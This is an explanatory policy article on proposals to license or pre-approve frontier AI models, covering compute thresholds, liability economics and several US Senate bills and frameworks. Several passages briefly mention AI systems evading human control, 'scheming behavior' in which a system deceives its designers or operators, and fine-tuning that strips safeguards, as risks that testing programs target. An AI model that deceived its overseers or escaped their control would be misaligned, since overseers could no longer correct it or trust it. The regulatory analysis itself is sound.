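# Premarket licensing and approval of AI models: proposals in Congress and the European Parliament, their costs and their effects on innovation

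## What premarket licensing and approval mean

Premarket licensing and approval rules forbid a developer to release an AI model until a public body, or an assessor recognised by that body, has agreed. Governments have long imposed such rules on medicines, airliners and banks. Most software has never needed approval of this kind. A company can sell a program as soon as it is finished, and answers for any damage afterwards. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to require approval before release for the most capable AI models, but Congress has passed none of them. The European Union has passed a law requiring some AI systems to be checked before sale, and China requires companies to file their generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public.

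### Kinds of regime

Press reports use "approval" for anything from a full veto to a requirement to fill in a form. Seven arrangements appear in the debate about AI.

| Regime | What the law requires | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| License | Permission to carry on an activity, which an authority can refuse or withdraw | A bank needs a license before it takes deposits |
| Premarket approval | An authority's agreement to the sale of one particular product, after reviewing it | A new prescription drug |
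| Conformity assessment | Proof before sale that a product meets legal requirements, from the maker itself or an outside body | A toy with the European CE mark |
| Registration | An entry in an official list, with no judgment on quality | A new company in the companies register |
| Pre-release access | Handing over the product, or information about it, a fixed number of days before release | A new ingredient in a US dietary supplement |
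| Audit | Examination of a firm's products or practices by an outsider, often after sale | The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts |
| Liability after harm | Nothing before release; whoever causes harm pays for it | A driver who injures a pedestrian |

A license allows a company to carry out an activity, while an approval allows it to sell a particular product. A licensed bank can usually launch a new savings account without further permission, but even an established drug company needs approval for each new medicine. In the United States, the drug rule came out of a scandal in the 1930s. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that an untested medicine killed patients at a time when no law governed the safety of such products. A year later, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review drugs before sale.

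Pre-release access resembles approval, but the developer does not need the regulator's permission to release a model. The FDA's rule for new ingredients in dietary supplements works in a similar way. The maker must send the agency safety evidence at least 75 days before sale, and after that it may sell the ingredient even if the agency has not replied. The rule gives the FDA time and information, but the agency must take action itself to stop the sale.

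Some bills let developers release models without prior approval but allow an agency or a court to block a particular model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft of this kind. Other legislators would rather make it easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's draft that would help people harmed by AI systems claim damages from the developers. One bill can combine several of these tools, so readers can learn little about it from its label.

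### Where the idea came from

The lawyer Andrew Tutt (2017) made an early and detailed case for premarket approval in *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt worried that nobody can predict when a machine-learning system will fail, or even explain the failure afterwards. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only guess why. Tutt wanted a federal agency that would set standards for most algorithms, require disclosure for some, and keep the most complex and dangerous off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use, with satisfactory measures against misuse. In an earlier blog post, Tutt (2016) gave the example of self-driving cars, which suit this test because a driving system has one intended use. A general-purpose language model has many possible uses, so what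 it must be safe and effective for has been an awkward question for every later proposal that borrows from drug law.

Congress took up the idea on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said his first step would be to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that the agency could be American or global. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for an FDA-like review before wide deployment, which is closer to approval than to licensing. The law firm Pillsbury counted senators from both parties (Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker) among the supporters of a federal AI agency.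 Two years later, however, Altman told the Senate that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

Most of the terms now used to discuss licensing come from a white paper that 24 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks published two months after the 2023 hearing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats licensing as a stricter option than voluntary certification or a supervisory authority that punishes firms after they break the rules. It reserves licenses for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker methods look inadequate, and warns that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. According to the paper, licensing also requires agreed safety standards, tests that can measure compliance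 with them, and a regulator with enough expert staff to be in place first.

### Six choices that define a scheme

Any bill in this field answers six questions, sometimes by leaving one blank.

1. Who is covered? A bill may draw the line at the computing power behind a model, at what the model can do, or at the developer's revenue. The people and companies on the wrong side of the line are its covered developers.

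2. What act is forbidden without permission? It may be training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it, which means making it available outside the developer's own custody. Drug law mostly controls sale, but Anderljung and colleagues doubted that control over release would suffice for AI, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies put models to work internally first. They pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill that Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described, would make laboratories get permission to work on "advanced" AI at all.

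3. What must the developer show? A bill can ask for a result (the model is safe) or for a procedure (the developer ran these tests and secured its computers in this way). Nobody can prove the first for a general-purpose model, so a bill that asks for it hands wide discretion to the judge. The second is easier to check and easier to satisfy without being safe.

4. Who judges? Candidates include a government agency, an outside assessor whom the developer pays, the developer itself, and a court.

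5. What happens when the deadline passes? If silence counts as consent, as with the supplement ingredient, an understaffed agency lets everything through. If silence counts as refusal, as with a drug, the same agency stops everything. A bill with no deadline is of the second type in practice.

6. What is the penalty? Anderljung and colleagues mentioned publishing offenders' names, fines, loss of the license and bans on individuals. According to Wilkins, the Ban Superintelligence Act would go up to 20 years in prison. A fixed fine can work as a price: a company that expects to earn a billion dollars from an early release will happily pay ten million for it.

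### Training compute as a legal line

Most AI bills answer the first question with a number such as 10^26. This is a compute threshold, a limit on the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count them in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of 10^26.

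Training compute appeals to legislators because developers know the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small firms and universities without naming them. Compute roughly tracks ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) called it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmark tests. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026).

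A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious estimate and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures count only notable models with their own training run, so a law that treats every later variant as a new model would cover more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a middle estimate of 165 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028, compared with 24 known at the end of 2024. An agency with the staff to examine five models a year would be overwhelmed within a few years unless someone raised the threshold.

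The same threshold also misses models that it arguably should cover. Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also shift compute from training to use, by letting the model reason for longer or try many times when it answers. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 in one that uses more compute when answering, which would put the second model below a 10^26 threshold.

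Few specialists therefore want to rely on compute alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as an initial metric for finding models that need a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also discusses it as an initial filter, along with alternatives such as capability tests and risk estimates.

### Capability definitions and open weights

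A capability-based definition directly targets the abilities that legislators fear. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" matters because if the definition covered only models with proven dangerous abilities, a developer would have to test a model before finding out whether the law required testing. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their wording was too vague for a statute.

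A model's abilities also change after release. Users of early language models found that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the answers, and connecting a model to a search engine or a calculator improves them further. An approval covers the model that the examiners saw, which may differ slightly from the one people use a year later. Compute is a suitable measure for duties that start before training and capability for decisions about release, so a bill that covers both stages probably needs both measures.

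How a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. Many companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers send questions over the internet, so the company can change a model or switch it off if something goes wrong. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify. No one can recall it the way a manufacturer can recall a drug, because every copy keeps working even if the developer deletes the original.

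In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites. Stanford researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA for under $600 to try to imitate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the imitation was weaker than ChatGPT, but the episode showed how little money it takes to alter a model once its weights are public. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Regulators can therefore stop open weights from spreading only by requiring permission before release, because a blocking order a month later would do very little. Refusing permission would also give up large benefits, since open models make AI cheaper and let academics study systems that they could never afford to train.

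### Acting before release or paying afterwards

Legal economists had compared prior regulation with liability long before anyone proposed licensing AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) wrote that the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

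*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the point about payment mathematically. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, and an accident would do harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A firm that must pay for all the harm faces this same sum, so it chooses the right precautions without a regulator. But a firm with assets A, smaller than h, can lose no more than A, so it minimises x + p(x)A instead and spends too little on precautions.

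Suppose a developer has $100 million and could cause an accident that costs $10 billion. A $5 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. That would reduce society's expected losses by $50 million but the developer's by only $500,000, because the developer can lose no more than the $100 million it has. It therefore leaves the precaution out. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes judgment-proof. Licensing is one way to address this problem. Shavell also lists minimum asset requirements and criminal liability, which legislators could adopt without having models reviewed.

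Liability also deters firms less when lawsuits may not succeed. Victims of a cyberattack, for example, may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker. If a firm is held liable for only one in ten of the harms it causes, damages would have to be ten times the harm to give it the right incentive, and a firm that cannot pay for the harm once cannot pay ten times that amount. For the worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, no payment would repair the damage.

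Knowledge is a harder case, because it supports arguments for both liability and premarket approval. The developer knows its model better than any official does, which in Shavell's framework favours liability, because the firm that understands the risk can choose the precautions and pay damages if it chooses badly. But outsiders cannot judge a danger if only the developer has the test results, and withholding permission until it hands them over is a strong way to get them. This works less well for dangers that the developer has also missed. Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model exhaustively, and the industry has learned much of what it knows about its models' weaknesses by releasing them to users.

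That limit leads to the first of three main objections to prior review, which is that examiners will pass some dangerous models and refuse some safe ones. The second is delay. While the examiners work, the public goes without a useful model, and so do people who would have used it to find security flaws or improve safety. The third is cost. An agency spends money on every application, including harmless ones, whereas a court spends money only when someone has been hurt. Shavell (2012) showed in a formal model that this gives the negligence rule, under which a court examines a firm's conduct only after harm, an inherent advantage in enforcement costs. Lawsuits are also expensive, however, and Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

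The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, warned that FDA-style oversight could turn into "check-box certification" and give companies a chance to capture their regulator. Anderljung and colleagues, who were open to licensing, accepted that regulation can strengthen established firms.

By Shavell's four factors, the case for requiring permission before release is strongest for a small class of models that could do more damage than their developers could pay for, in ways that victims could not trace. For an ordinary chatbot that might give a customer the wrong refund, liability controls the risk at lower cost. Much of the disagreement about AI licensing is over how large the dangerous class is, which the factors do not settle.

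Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argued in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that safety standards set in advance can encourage entry and innovation, because courts make mistakes and a firm that cannot predict what a jury will decide may stay out of a market altogether. Their result holds only if firms that comply with the standards face reduced liability or none. An AI bill that requires a license but leaves liability unchanged would impose the cost of compliance on developers without that protection.

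## The first licensing proposals in Congress, 2023–2024

On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which proposed a licensing agency for AI. They led the Senate subcommittee that Altman had asked for such an agency less than four months earlier. Kang (2023), in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, called the one-page framework "sweeping". More detailed proposals came in 2024 from a group of senators led by Mitt Romney and from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington.

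### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The text published by Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would share enforcement with other authorities, possibly including state attorneys general. The body's staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep the industry from capturing it.

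This kind of license is granted to a company, which must show that it has a testing program. The proposal's text does not require an official to review a particular model's test results and approve its release. A licensed developer could probably have released new models without separate approval, unless the eventual bill had added a review of each one.

The senators were clearest on two of the six design questions. A new body would do the judging, and developers would have to show that they had certain procedures in place, with no required result. The senators described the covered companies only by example, using GPT-4 and facial recognition. The first suggests a law that applies based on a model's ability or compute, which would have covered only a handful of companies in 2023, while the second suggests one that applies based on use, which would cover many small vendors.

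The senators also did not make clear which activities would require a license. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) reasonably took the plan to mean that companies would need a license to develop such models, but the senators did not say whether an unlicensed company could train a model and keep it in-house. They set no deadline for a decision, no grounds for refusal and no penalty for operating without a license. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the government would need definitions before it could license AI firms properly. CSET was sympathetic to licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee that June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

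The rest of the page covers liability, export controls, transparency and consumer protection. Victims could sue AI companies directly, and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not apply to AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected that this could lead to many lawsuits. The senators' proposal would therefore have added a licensing requirement to this liability, and companies that complied could still have been sued.

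Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on the framework on September 12, with three witnesses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing, which the company had proposed that May. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that half measures such as transparency rules and ethics principles would do too little on their own. Microsoft's support is little evidence that licensing would be affordable, because a company of that size can meet almost any fixed compliance cost and some of its competitors cannot.

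Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Hawley said that the framework's principles "should form the backbone" of AI regulation and that the only question was whether Congress had the will, according to Al-Masud, a lawyer at Burges Salmon. The two senators introduced no bill based on the framework in 2023 or 2024, and the legislation they introduced in 2025 had a different design.

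### The Romney group's framework of April 2024

Romney, a Republican from Utah, published a narrower plan on April 16, 2024, with Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine). The two-page text, reproduced on AGORA's archive page *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), addresses only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

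The senators wanted the government involved at three points. Anyone selling or renting out large amounts of computing power would have to verify customers' identities and report large purchases. Before starting a training run, a developer would have to notify the oversight body, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. Before release, the developer would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license". Each license would cover one model and depend on an evaluation of that model, so it would work like the approval of a new drug.

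The licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers or to the public in limited form. This is sensible because the regulator could demand the strongest evidence for open release, the only kind of release it cannot reverse. It could also allow a restricted release instead of having to either approve a model fully or reject it.

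The senators left open who would run the oversight, listing four options: an interagency coordinating body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency.

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King responded to worries about innovation by keeping their framework's coverage narrow. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed" and promises safeguards for only the very largest. The senators asked for comments by May 17.

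The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the loss of human control over AI, praised the plan in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) as one of the first legislative efforts to address extreme risks directly. But it objected that the four dangers all involve people misusing a model. An AI system that its developers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even if its users mean well, and an examiner allowed to look only for weapons risks would have no reason to refuse it.

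The senators had addressed their plan to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, who published their own "roadmap" that May. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, complained that the roadmap left committees to draft the legislation and could delay it until too late. It wanted audits, licensing and pre-deployment assessment for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

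### How S. 5616 dropped the license

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, introduced a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It is much more precise than the framework but considerably weaker.

| Question | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens before training? | The developer notifies the oversight body | No notice |
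| What happens before release? | Evaluation, then a license | The developer runs an official test and sends in the results; the office may review them |
| What if the authority does nothing? | No license, so no release | Release can go ahead |
| What can the authority decide? | Open release, limited release or refusal | Prohibit the release or leave it alone |
| Which dangers count? | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
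| Who decides? | Four options | A new office in the Department of Commerce |
| What are the penalties? | None given | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |

FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) reported a 90-day review window and a "presumption of approval". That phrase does not appear in the bill, S. 5616, but it describes the effect fairly well. The bill would require developers to give notice and allow the government to issue blocking orders, but developers would not receive permits.

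The president would appoint an under secretary, with the Senate's consent, to lead the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The appointee would need a background in national security. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules and set their pay freely, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorised $50 million.

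The sponsors kept the 10^26 threshold and the requirement that a model be general-purpose or designed for one of the dangerous fields. They added that the model must be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this clause would exclude unreleased models, which are the ones the office would review. A court would probably read the clause in light of the bill's purpose, but a developer could have argued for the literal reading.

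The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them. In the announcement of the bill by Senator King's office, the sponsors again described the covered models as "still yet to be developed", and Grok-3 crossed the threshold two months later.

The bill also counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. A three-person firm that fine-tuned an open-weight covered model for hospitals and offered it to customers would have had to run the official test, notify the office and meet federal cybersecurity standards. The bill has no exemption for small firms. The sponsors declared in its opening findings that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but that declaration creates no rights.

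Within a year the office would design an evaluation for developers to run on their own models, which FedScoop called a take-home test. It would measure how much a model raises the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared under the bill with what a person could do without access to any covered model. A new model would therefore count as raising the risk even if a competitor had already released one that gives a would-be attacker the same help. This prevents developers from using each release to justify the next, but it also means the office could block a model that adds no risk beyond that of models already available.

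The under secretary may prohibit a release only after a review and a finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of these five kinds. Loss of control, fraud and discrimination are not grounds for prohibiting a release, and the office cannot require developers to run its evaluation for those risks. MIRI's objection to the framework also applies to the bill.

**Data centres and chips.** Owners of very large data centres would have to report each site's location and owner. The threshold is a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing companies would have to collect the names, locations and ultimate owners of their foreign customers. These rules partly make up for the missing training notice, since the office would know where someone could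 train a covered model, but not whether anyone was doing so.

### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 1.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold. Under the April 2024 framework, the developer would have notified the oversight body before starting. Under S. 5616, with the office running and its regulations in force, the process would be as follows.

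1. The developer starts training without telling anyone. In a data centre at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, this takes about seven weeks. During that time the developer must follow the office's standards for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and federal standards for protecting the weights.
2. The developer runs the official test on the finished model and sends the office the results with a written notice that it intends to release.
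3. The office accepts the notice. Call this day 0. The review clock starts on acceptance, which the bill does not define, so an overloaded office could gain time by being slow to accept.
4. The under secretary decides whether to open a review. If not, the procedure is over and the developer can release.
5. If there is a review, officials score the test results against a standard rubric and may ask for more material. They must finish by day 90 and tell the developer the result within five more days.
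6. Suppose they find that the model gives too much help with designing pathogens, and the under secretary prohibits the release. The developer gets an explanation and technical feedback.
7. The developer spends 30 days on better safeguards and asks for a second review at about day 125. The office must carry this one out, and has another 90 days. If the answer is still no, the developer can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days too. A final refusal could arrive about ten months after the first notice.

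The bill leaves a gap between steps 3 and 5. It forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but it does not expressly forbid release during a review. A developer could submit its results one day and publish the weights the next. The bill allows regulations on timelines, so the Secretary could have closed the gap and presumably would have. Without such a rule, the office must finish its review within 90 days, but the developer does not have to wait for it.

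King's office compared the procedure to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies. The comparison fits the review itself but not the release of open weights, because the government can undo a foreign purchase and cannot undo a public download.

The penalties also have a gap, because prison is only for people who knowingly release a model after it has been prohibited. A developer that never sent the notice could not have received a prohibition, so it would face fines of at most $1 million a day, or $90 million for the length of a review. A leading company with a valuable model might find that worth paying. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance, which is probably a stronger threat than the fines.

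S. 5616 had no realistic chance of passing because its sponsors introduced it in the last weeks of the session, when Romney was about to retire. It expired with all other pending bills when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in a science policy bill tracker, lists the bill's introduction as the only action, and AGORA marks it as defunct.

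### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The strictest proposal of the period came from outside Congress, and no member introduced it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in March 2024 and formally announced it on April 9. CAIP offered the text for congressional offices to use in whole or in part (*Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024). In *RTFB* (2024), the blogger thezvi reviewed the proposal section by section and broadly supported it, with many complaints.

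CAIP wanted a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those with less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At first, those with 10^24 or more that belong in no higher tier | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop training on reaching 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
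| High concern | Those with an ability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to write within 30 months |

The medium tier starts at a hundredth of the threshold in S. 5616 and a tenth of the EU's, so the agency would have had many registrations to read. thezvi thought this threshold was too low. But the monthly tests address a weakness of compute thresholds, because a model that turned out more capable than expected would move up a tier regardless of how much compute had been used to train it.

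Under CAIP's proposal, a high-concern system would need up to four permits, for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment. Each permit would be specific. The deployment permit, for example, would cover the final version of a model and a stated set of users, and a developer that substantially changed either would have to apply again. The proposal would restrict more activities than either group of senators had proposed, since a developer would need permission to train, keep or release a high-concern model. Makers of specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

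A panel of three officials, chosen at random, would decide each application within 60 days, though the draft provides for the case where the agency lacks the capacity to meet that deadline. Since a developer could not proceed without the permit, a late decision would amount to a temporary refusal. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board and then to the courts.

The panels would score applications, and thezvi worried most about how much discretion this gave them. For deployment they would consider, among other things, evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" (that it reliably does what its developers intend), plans to monitor it and shut it down, and its potential to help with weapons or to spread by itself. They would also weigh the applicant's resources and reputation. Newcomers lack the record that an established laboratory can point to, and thezvi feared that officials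 could use these criteria to favour insiders or to punish a company that had annoyed the government. A developer might also spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it would need for release.

By thezvi's count, open-weight models would fail on five of the eight considerations for deployment, including the plans for tracing a model and shutting it down. Under CAIP's proposal, the agency would weigh the benefits of openness and make no automatic determinations, but thezvi did not see how a panel could apply the criteria honestly and still approve an open-weight model.

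The CAIP proposal would have set prison terms of 10 to 25 years for the worst offences, such as training a model after the agency had refused a permit. Training one without ever applying for a permit would have been only a misdemeanour. thezvi disliked this incentive to avoid the agency. S. 5616 creates a similar one, because a developer risks less by staying away from the regulator than by defying it. The CAIP proposal would also have made developers strictly liable for harm and let the president suspend permits and seize model weights during an emergency lasting up to a year.

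Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech before publication, and American courts accept such rules far less readily than punishment afterwards. The objection applies only if releasing a model counts as speech, which was unsettled. If it does, the objection could also apply to the blocking power in S. 5616. The policy analyst Matt Mittelsteadt attacked a clause under which courts were to amend any unconstitutional part to preserve as much safety as the Constitution permits. He read it as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply. thezvi found the clause more reasonable on a second reading, because it would let courts strike down more of the law than usual where keeping the remainder would do harm.

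Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, answered the critics at length in 2025. Some had objected that such rules would hand the lead to China. Green-Lowe replied that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American work, so better security at American laboratories would slow them more than the audits would slow American developers. This argument is plausible for stolen weights but weaker for published research, which security rules would not affect. Green-Lowe also criticised Blumenthal and Hawley for never turning their one-page framework into legislation, and Romney's bill for not addressing AI that does not share human values or that upsets the global balance of power.

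By then CAIP itself had rewritten its 2024 bill to appeal to Republicans. The April 2025 version had less bureaucracy and relied more on private auditors. An independent auditor would check a model first, and a small government office could block deployment if the audit did not satisfy it. Developers that spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). Green-Lowe reported that congressional staff responded with blank stares to talk of a ban on superintelligence research but were interested in mandatory audits. After more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, CAIP still had no sponsor for the bill, and it closed soon afterwards for lack of money.

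## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: federal testing as a condition of release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), dated September 29, 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers of the largest AI models to release them without taking part. Unlike the framework the two had published two years earlier, the bill would not require a license. Congress would decide whether to license AI after the program had produced some results.

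### What developers would have to do

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. S. 5616 uses the same threshold but adds a condition about the model's purpose. The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which is as hard as passing an ordinary law. The secretary could not, without Congress, raise the threshold if too many models crossed it or lower it if smaller models became dangerous.

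To "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise give anyone access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing open weights but excludes using a model only inside the company.

A covered developer would have to participate in the program and give the secretary, on request, the materials the program needs. These could include the model's code, weights, training data and user interface, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Anyone who violated either requirement or the deployment ban would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

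In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI praised the bill but regretted that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. Developers would not have to tell the department about a training run. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the duty to answer requests applies even before release. If officials heard about a model in training, they could probably ask for it. The developer might reply that the law covers only a system that "was trained" with 10^26 operations, and that its own had not yet reached that threshold.

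The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would offer classified tests, with red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and arrange blind evaluations by outside assessors where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found.

The testers would look for more kinds of danger than S. 5616 covers. Besides weapons and attacks on infrastructure, they would look for loss of control, "scheming behavior" (an AI system deceiving its designers or operators) and the erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. This addresses MIRI's complaint about the Romney plan, which dealt only with misuse by people. But some of the definitions are very loose. A loss-of-control scenario includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told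 it to use Spanish. Such a loose definition does little harm in a program that collects data, but it would matter if a later law used it as a ground for refusing a license.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban on release is in a separate section with no end date. If the program ended, the bill, read literally, would still require developers to take part in it. The duties also apply from enactment, though the program might not open for 90 days. A court would probably excuse developers in both periods, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

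| Question | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| How does the government learn of a planned release? | The developer sends a notice and test results | The developer need not give notice; the department asks for what it wants |
| Who runs the tests? | The developer, using an official test | The department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| How long may a review take? | 90 days | No limit |
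| Can officials prohibit a release? | Yes, for five kinds of national security risk | No express power |
| Where can a developer appeal? | To the Secretary of Commerce | No procedure |
| How large are the fines? | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Is there a prison term? | Up to 10 years | None |
| How much money does the bill authorise? | $50 million | None |

### Taking part without having to pass

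The bill contains no safety criteria and does not require official clearance, but several news reports made it sound like drug approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", and that fines would build up for each day it operated without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment". The sponsors' announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), was closer to the text, describing a duty to submit product information before deployment.

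If the red team found that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, the department would have to include the finding in its report to the developer and could recommend containment measures. But a developer that had handed over everything the department asked for and allowed the testing would have complied with the law, so it could release the model the next day. The secretary could warn Congress but could not use S. 2938 to stop the release. Under S. 5616, the same finding could have justified a prohibition.

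The bill does not clearly require testing before release. The program has to "offer" testing, but the bill sets no date for the tests to start or finish. Developers need not announce a release, so the department might first learn of a model from the news. A developer that had received no request could reasonably argue that it was complying with the law. This could happen often, because the bill provides no new money for the program.

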